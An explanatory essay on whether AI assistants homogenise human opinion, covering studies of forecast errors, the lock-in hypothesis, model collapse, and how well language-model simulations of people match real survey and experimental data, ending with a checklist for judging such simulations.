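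The figure is less striking than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who know nothing could each pick a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 for every question. If half the answers turn out to be yes, both will be about 0.5 too low on those questions and about 0.5 too high on the others, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99 even though they share no information or bias. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those human figures come from other research. A fair comparison would score people and models the same way on the same questions.

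Spiro then checked whether the models' opinions had spread to the site's users. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' estimates, but they had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in. After adjusting for this, Spiro found that a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points towards the models, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

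This is weak evidence of no effect, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It allowed only a few months for people to take up ChatGPT, and it used newer models that nobody could have consulted in early 2023. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to AI, since the crowd was more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. People who ask a chatbot about a subject they don't know may be easier to sway.

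Spiro also compared how human and model errors were distributed across five subjects. The correlation between the two was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from human writing. If so, an assistant may confirm people's mistakes more often than it introduces new ones. The idea is plausible, but five subjects are very few, and the change in correlation was not statistically significant.

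### The lock-in hypothesis

So far the assistant's view has been fixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that also learns from its users. The assistant repeats its users' beliefs back to them, and they become more confident because they take this as independent confirmation. The assistant then learns from these more confident users, so both it and they count the same evidence repeatedly.

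In their mathematical model, each user keeps receiving noisy but unbiased evidence about some quantity. The group nevertheless settles on a false value if

(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the assistant trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the assistant. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The left side works like a reproduction number, because it is the factor by which confidence grows on a round trip from the users to the assistant and back. With 100 users, a trust of slightly over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

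Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, so lock-in isn't certain even with millions of users. If the assistant averages its users' beliefs and doesn't count each one as extra evidence, λ₁ is one divided by the number of users. The condition is then λ₂ > 1, so lock-in happens only if people trust the assistant more than themselves. As with attachment to a first opinion, the forecast depends on a quantity that is hard to measure.

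Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all played by a small language model. The agents stated their beliefs on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the authority summarized these, and the agents then updated their beliefs. In every simulation, the group converged on a view near one extreme.

Whether language models can stand in for people is a separate problem, but this result needs a control even as a finding about language models. Fadel and colleagues included one in their experiment, in which 25 agents discussed contested topics for ten rounds. Agents that saw only their own earlier replies still lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average. Agents in groups ended up with less variance than the solitary ones in 98 of 108 runs, so interaction mattered, but without the solitary agents the whole loss would have looked like an effect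 of interaction.

For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The trend also shifted towards less variety on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. This could be evidence of the loop, because the newer versions had learned from more recent human data. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. A new version might also change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe.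 Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and want randomised trials.

### Model collapse as a test of a prediction

A related prediction is now old enough to check. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models degrade when each generation trains on the previous one's output, which they called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose 1% of texts express an unusual view, and each new model trains on 100 texts written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 expresses that view, in which case no later model can learn it.

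Shumailov's team trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text the previous model had generated. The models became worse at predicting real text, and later generations produced strange, repetitive passages. When the team kept 10% of the original data in every round, the damage was minor.

In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that AI text is added to human text rather than replacing it. In a simple statistical model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation value. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

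The forecast of model collapse, that AI would get worse once its own writing filled the web, has so far been wrong. Models released since 2024 are far more capable than earlier ones. Whether new models would get worse if they learned mainly from older models' output remains untested, because developers have avoided this by keeping their human text and selecting the AI text they add.

More capable models can still give less varied answers, though the evidence that they do is mixed. Parikh found that newer models from six large developers tended to give more conventional answers than their predecessors. But there was no overall trend after adjusting for each model's tier in its company's range, and Anthropic's Claude models became more conventional for several releases and then less so. Parikh also tested open models whose developers had published intermediate versions. These models moved most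 towards common answers when developers trained them on examples of good replies, after the initial training on large amounts of text. Because this later training can narrow a model's answers, narrow answers alone don't show that AI text has contaminated the web.

### The survey that would settle the question

The European Social Survey is the best place to start, because it has asked people across Europe many of the same questions every two years since 2002 and so shows how much opinions varied before ChatGPT was released in 2022. But it interviews different people each time, so it can't track how individuals' opinions change, and any narrowing of opinion since 2022 could have many causes besides AI.

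Like the hub for AI harms described earlier, the survey would need a fixed panel and randomly assigned access to AI to isolate AI's effect. The panel would answer several times a year for at least five years. Some groups would get free access to different assistants, and one group would not. The survey would have to report the full distribution of answers, because the bounded-confidence example shows that many people can come to agree while the overall spread hardly changes.

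Such a panel is feasible. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 3,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the spread of opinion. Fewer than 200 per group would be enough to detect the 19% fall in the example with an attachment of 0.3. Modellers could use each wave to test their forecasts against the no-change baseline.

After a year or two, some members should stop using their assistant. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they would drift back to their first opinions, and the speed of the drift would show how strongly they were attached to those opinions. If they had no such attachment and nothing else influenced them, they would keep the opinions they held when they stopped using the assistant.

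## Can simulated people built from language models stand in for real ones?

A five-year panel survey is slow and expensive, so many researchers instead run simulations in which language models play the people. The lock-in experiment with 100 agents and an "authority" was one of these. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on March 31, 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. These simulations can support claims about society only if the simulated people respond as real people would.

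### How a generative simulation works

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, built a fairly typical one to study echo chambers, in which people mostly interact with others who agree with them:

1. They wrote a persona for each of 100 agents, with a short biography and a fixed position on regulating advanced AI.
2. They placed the agents in a network where a few had many contacts and most had few. Agents could see posts only from their own contacts.
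3. In each of 15 rounds, the program gave every active agent its persona, a limited memory of recent events and some of its contacts' latest posts.
4. The agent chose whether to post, repost, reply or do nothing, which changed what its contacts could see in the next round.
5. The researchers then measured how much of the interaction was between agents on the same side. They ran each version 30 times, because identical simulations can end differently.

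Language models are attractive for simulating people mainly because nobody has to write the rules of behaviour. In Schelling's grid, the modeller sets the rule for when an agent moves, but a language model can respond to the wording of an actual post. Simulations can also be large. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a run with 19,235 agents over 15 steps, which took about 275,000 calls to a language model. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists studies that have used such agents to explore vaccine hesitancy and the effects of a universal basic income.

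### How closely simulated people match real ones

The best evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these tasks two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would.

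The original version became known for finding that the agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later, a figure *Conditional Endorsement* still quotes. The figure is less impressive when compared with a baseline. The researchers have since redone the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and in that version, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure without using any information about individuals.

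| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Language model given demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

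Many simulations give their agents only a demographic profile, which barely helped here, but the interviews helped a lot. A conventional statistical model scored 72.6%, almost as high as the best simulation, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, which researchers don't have when a question is new.

The simulations were worse at predicting behaviour. In the economic games, none did better than simply predicting that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players' choices were also closer to the ones that maximise earnings than real people's choices were.

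Simulated answers can also vary too little across a population, even when they are accurate for individuals. With demographic profiles, the simulated answers had only 70% of the real spread (standard deviation). The interview and survey data raised this to 87%. This matters for cascades, which often start with unusual people. Suppose willingness to join a protest follows a bell curve, and only people more than two real standard deviations above the average will go first. They make up about 2.3% of the real population, but only about 0.2% of a simulated one with 70% of the spread.

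Simulated attitudes also correlated too strongly with ideology. The average correlation was 0.57 for demographic profiles and 0.38 for the richest profiles, compared with 0.26 among the participants. A polarization study using these agents would therefore start with a population that was too divided.

In the five experiments, the simulations ranked the effects well by size (a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects) but typically overstated them by a factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on the simulated effect would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. Five experiments are too few to show how well the simulations would rank effects in other experiments.

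In a later test, a simulation did outperform a statistical model based on demographics. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the simulation got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model. On questions held back from training, the simulation's error was 12% lower.

### How researchers check simulated societies

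In all these tests, the simulated people answered alone. Claims about contagion or polarization depend on how simulated people respond to each other, which researchers have tested much less carefully.

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language models represented people. Subjective checks were the only main form of validation in 22 of the studies, and 15 of those used no other kind. In some studies, paid online workers, the researchers themselves or another language model judged whether the agents seemed believable. In others, the researchers noted that the simulation resembled a well-known social pattern. Language models are trained to produce plausible text, so believability is an easy test for them to pass.

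The stronger studies compared their results with human data, but often on the wrong feature. For example, researchers might build a social media simulation to study how a ranking algorithm affects what spreads, but validate it by comparing the style of simulated and real posts. What spreads depends on when and how users react to each other. If each post by a real user leads to 0.45 further shares on average (a reproduction number of 0.45), the average cascade is about two posts. Simulated users who write in the same style but share twice as often would produce an average cascade of ten.

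One of the 35 studies compared its agents' reactions with people's and found that the agents tended to follow the first vote on a Reddit comment more strongly than people do. In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, language models followed the crowd less than people did. A modeller therefore can't correct for the error by assuming that agents always conform too much.

Larooij and Törnberg also found that most studies relied on a single run. Their published version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, raises the problem of data leakage, because models have learned from the scientific literature. One person classified all the studies. The search ended in March 2025, so the counts may not describe newer work.

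### What happens when the prompt or the model changes

Ye and colleagues tested how much small choices matter in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

The researchers told the agents to be strategic and maximise their points, but varied the format of these instructions. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the instructions were a bulleted list than when they were a paragraph. The gap was about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

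Other choices had less effect. Changing how the program presented the history of the game made little difference. In the echo-chamber simulation, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions that were between agents on the same side from 54% to 57%, and changing the length of their memory had no significant effect.

That share also rose from 46% to 54% when like-minded agents were slightly more likely to be linked at the start. A society with different friendships may well behave differently, so this sensitivity isn't a fault. But switching from a paragraph to a list changes nothing about the society, so any finding that depends on that switch reflects how the software works.

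Ye and colleagues therefore call for robustness audits, in which researchers vary such details and claim only the findings that hold up across the variations. They would require little auditing for a study that suggests a hypothesis, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one that recommends a policy. An obvious objection is that audits take too much computation. Testing three formats on four models with 30 runs each takes 360 runs, or almost 100 million calls for a simulation as large as the one in *SocioVerse2*. Ye and colleagues suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and reporting which ones went untested. Researchers could also audit a smaller version of the simulation, although the results might not apply at full size.

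A simulation can pass an audit and still be wrong about people. Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so four models could agree on a wrong result.

They may not agree at all. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. Half the agents began strongly agreeing that it was, and half began strongly disagreeing. In each of 100 rounds, every agent debated a randomly chosen contact and could then move one step towards or away from the contact's view on a seven-point scale. The researchers repeated this ten times on each of five networks, ranging from one that linked only agents with opposite views to one that linked only agents with the same view.

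When the agents ran on Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, they drifted towards agreeing that it was the same ship, except on the fully segregated network, where opinions stayed fragmented. With Gemma 3, a small model from Google, the population stayed split about 50–50 on every network. A researcher using only Llama might have concluded that contact between opposing groups shifts opinions, while one using only Gemma might have concluded that it has no effect.

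Once the program told agents what their contacts thought, the Gemma agents changed their opinions too. When only 10% of agents agreed at the start, agreement became the dominant view among Llama agents on every network except the fully segregated one. Among Gemma agents, it spread widely only on the network that linked agents exclusively to opponents. No human group took part in the debates, so the study can't show whether either model behaves like people.

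### Simulated belief in false claims

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared simulated answers with human ones. The human answers came from three surveys of 1,571 people in total in the United States and South Korea, about false claims on health, climate and pandemic politics, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. For each respondent, the researchers gave a range of language models a profile that included demographics, attitudes, media habits and information about the people the respondent talked to. The models then rated how accurate each claim was and how willing the simulated person would be to share it.

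| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Share of the variation in answers that the profiles explain | 4% to 23% | 58% to 87% |
| Effect of removing information about personal contacts | Predictions get worse | Little or no change |

Part of the contrast may arise because Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers before calculating these figures, which removes random variation that individual human answers still contain. Averaging is less likely to explain why personal contacts hardly mattered.

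A simulation with these errors could make fact-checking look more effective than it is. Suppose people share climate claims because they believe them. A correction that lowered belief by one standard deviation would then reduce willingness to share by about 0.4 standard deviations based on the human correlation, but by almost 1 standard deviation in the simulation.

The neglect of personal contacts is a particular problem for contagion models, which describe how contacts influence people. But reading about someone's friends in a profile is different from receiving a message from them, and the Gemma agents responded strongly once they knew their contacts' opinions. A simulation might therefore understate the influence of long-standing relationships and overstate the influence of the latest message.

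### Does more detail produce more varied opinions?

Modellers often try to make simulated people less alike by writing longer personas. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested whether this works on seven models, using 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users. The personas ranged from one sentence naming an occupation to a biography of about 150 words. Yao measured variety mainly by the average difference in meaning between opinions.

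The single sentence provided most of the gain. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and it reduced variety in three of the models. Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives or raising the randomness setting had almost no effect.

Personas added less variety of opinion when agents could discuss their answers. When each agent answered follow-up questions alone, the most detailed personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% compared with having no persona. When agents were in groups of five and could read each other's answers, the increase was 15%. So if simulated citizens converge after talking, that may reflect how language models behave in groups.

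These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, who found that more information improved their simulations. But Park's information came from real people, while Yao used invented personas. The length of Park's interviews also mattered little, since removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Variety also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Yao acknowledges. If 90% of the public holds one view and 10% holds another, a simulation that splits evenly among five views is more varied than the public but models it less accurately.

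### Models of people and models of AI agents

Researchers can also use language models to study AI agents themselves, as Baumann and Starnini did when they measured networks of AI agents. The debate about the ship gives contradictory predictions about people, but both results can be correct for AI agents, because Llama and Gemma are different models. Studying AI agents this way matters more now that they have social networks of their own, such as Moltbook.

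The simulation still has to match the deployed agents, and a close approximation may not be enough if changing a paragraph to a list can shift cooperation by 76 points.

Some questions involve both AI agents and people. Researchers studying a swarm of fake accounts can run the AI directly to learn whether the accounts coordinate, but they need real voters to learn whether voters would believe them.

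A simulation without human data can still suggest what to investigate. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, had language models play AI companies, investors and a regulator, while consumers followed fixed rules. Keeping test questions secret narrowed the gap between companies' test scores and user satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, not a prediction. Others could look for the same pattern in real test scores and user surveys.

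### Checks for a reader

- Find out whether the agents represent people or AI systems. If they represent people, look for human data on the outcome that the conclusion is about.
- Compare the simulation with a simple rival, such as giving everyone the most common answer or predicting no change.
- Check whether the simulated population has the right spread of answers as well as the right average.
- Look for repeated runs, and for results from more than one model and more than one format of the same prompt.
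- Read the prompt for instructions that give away the result. For *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), the researchers avoided any wording that presupposed an outcome and never told the agents that they were in an experiment.
- If the agents' opinions converge, look for a control group of agents that never met.
- Ask whether the model could have read about the result during training. Predicting an experiment that nobody has yet run is a much harder test than reproducing a famous one.
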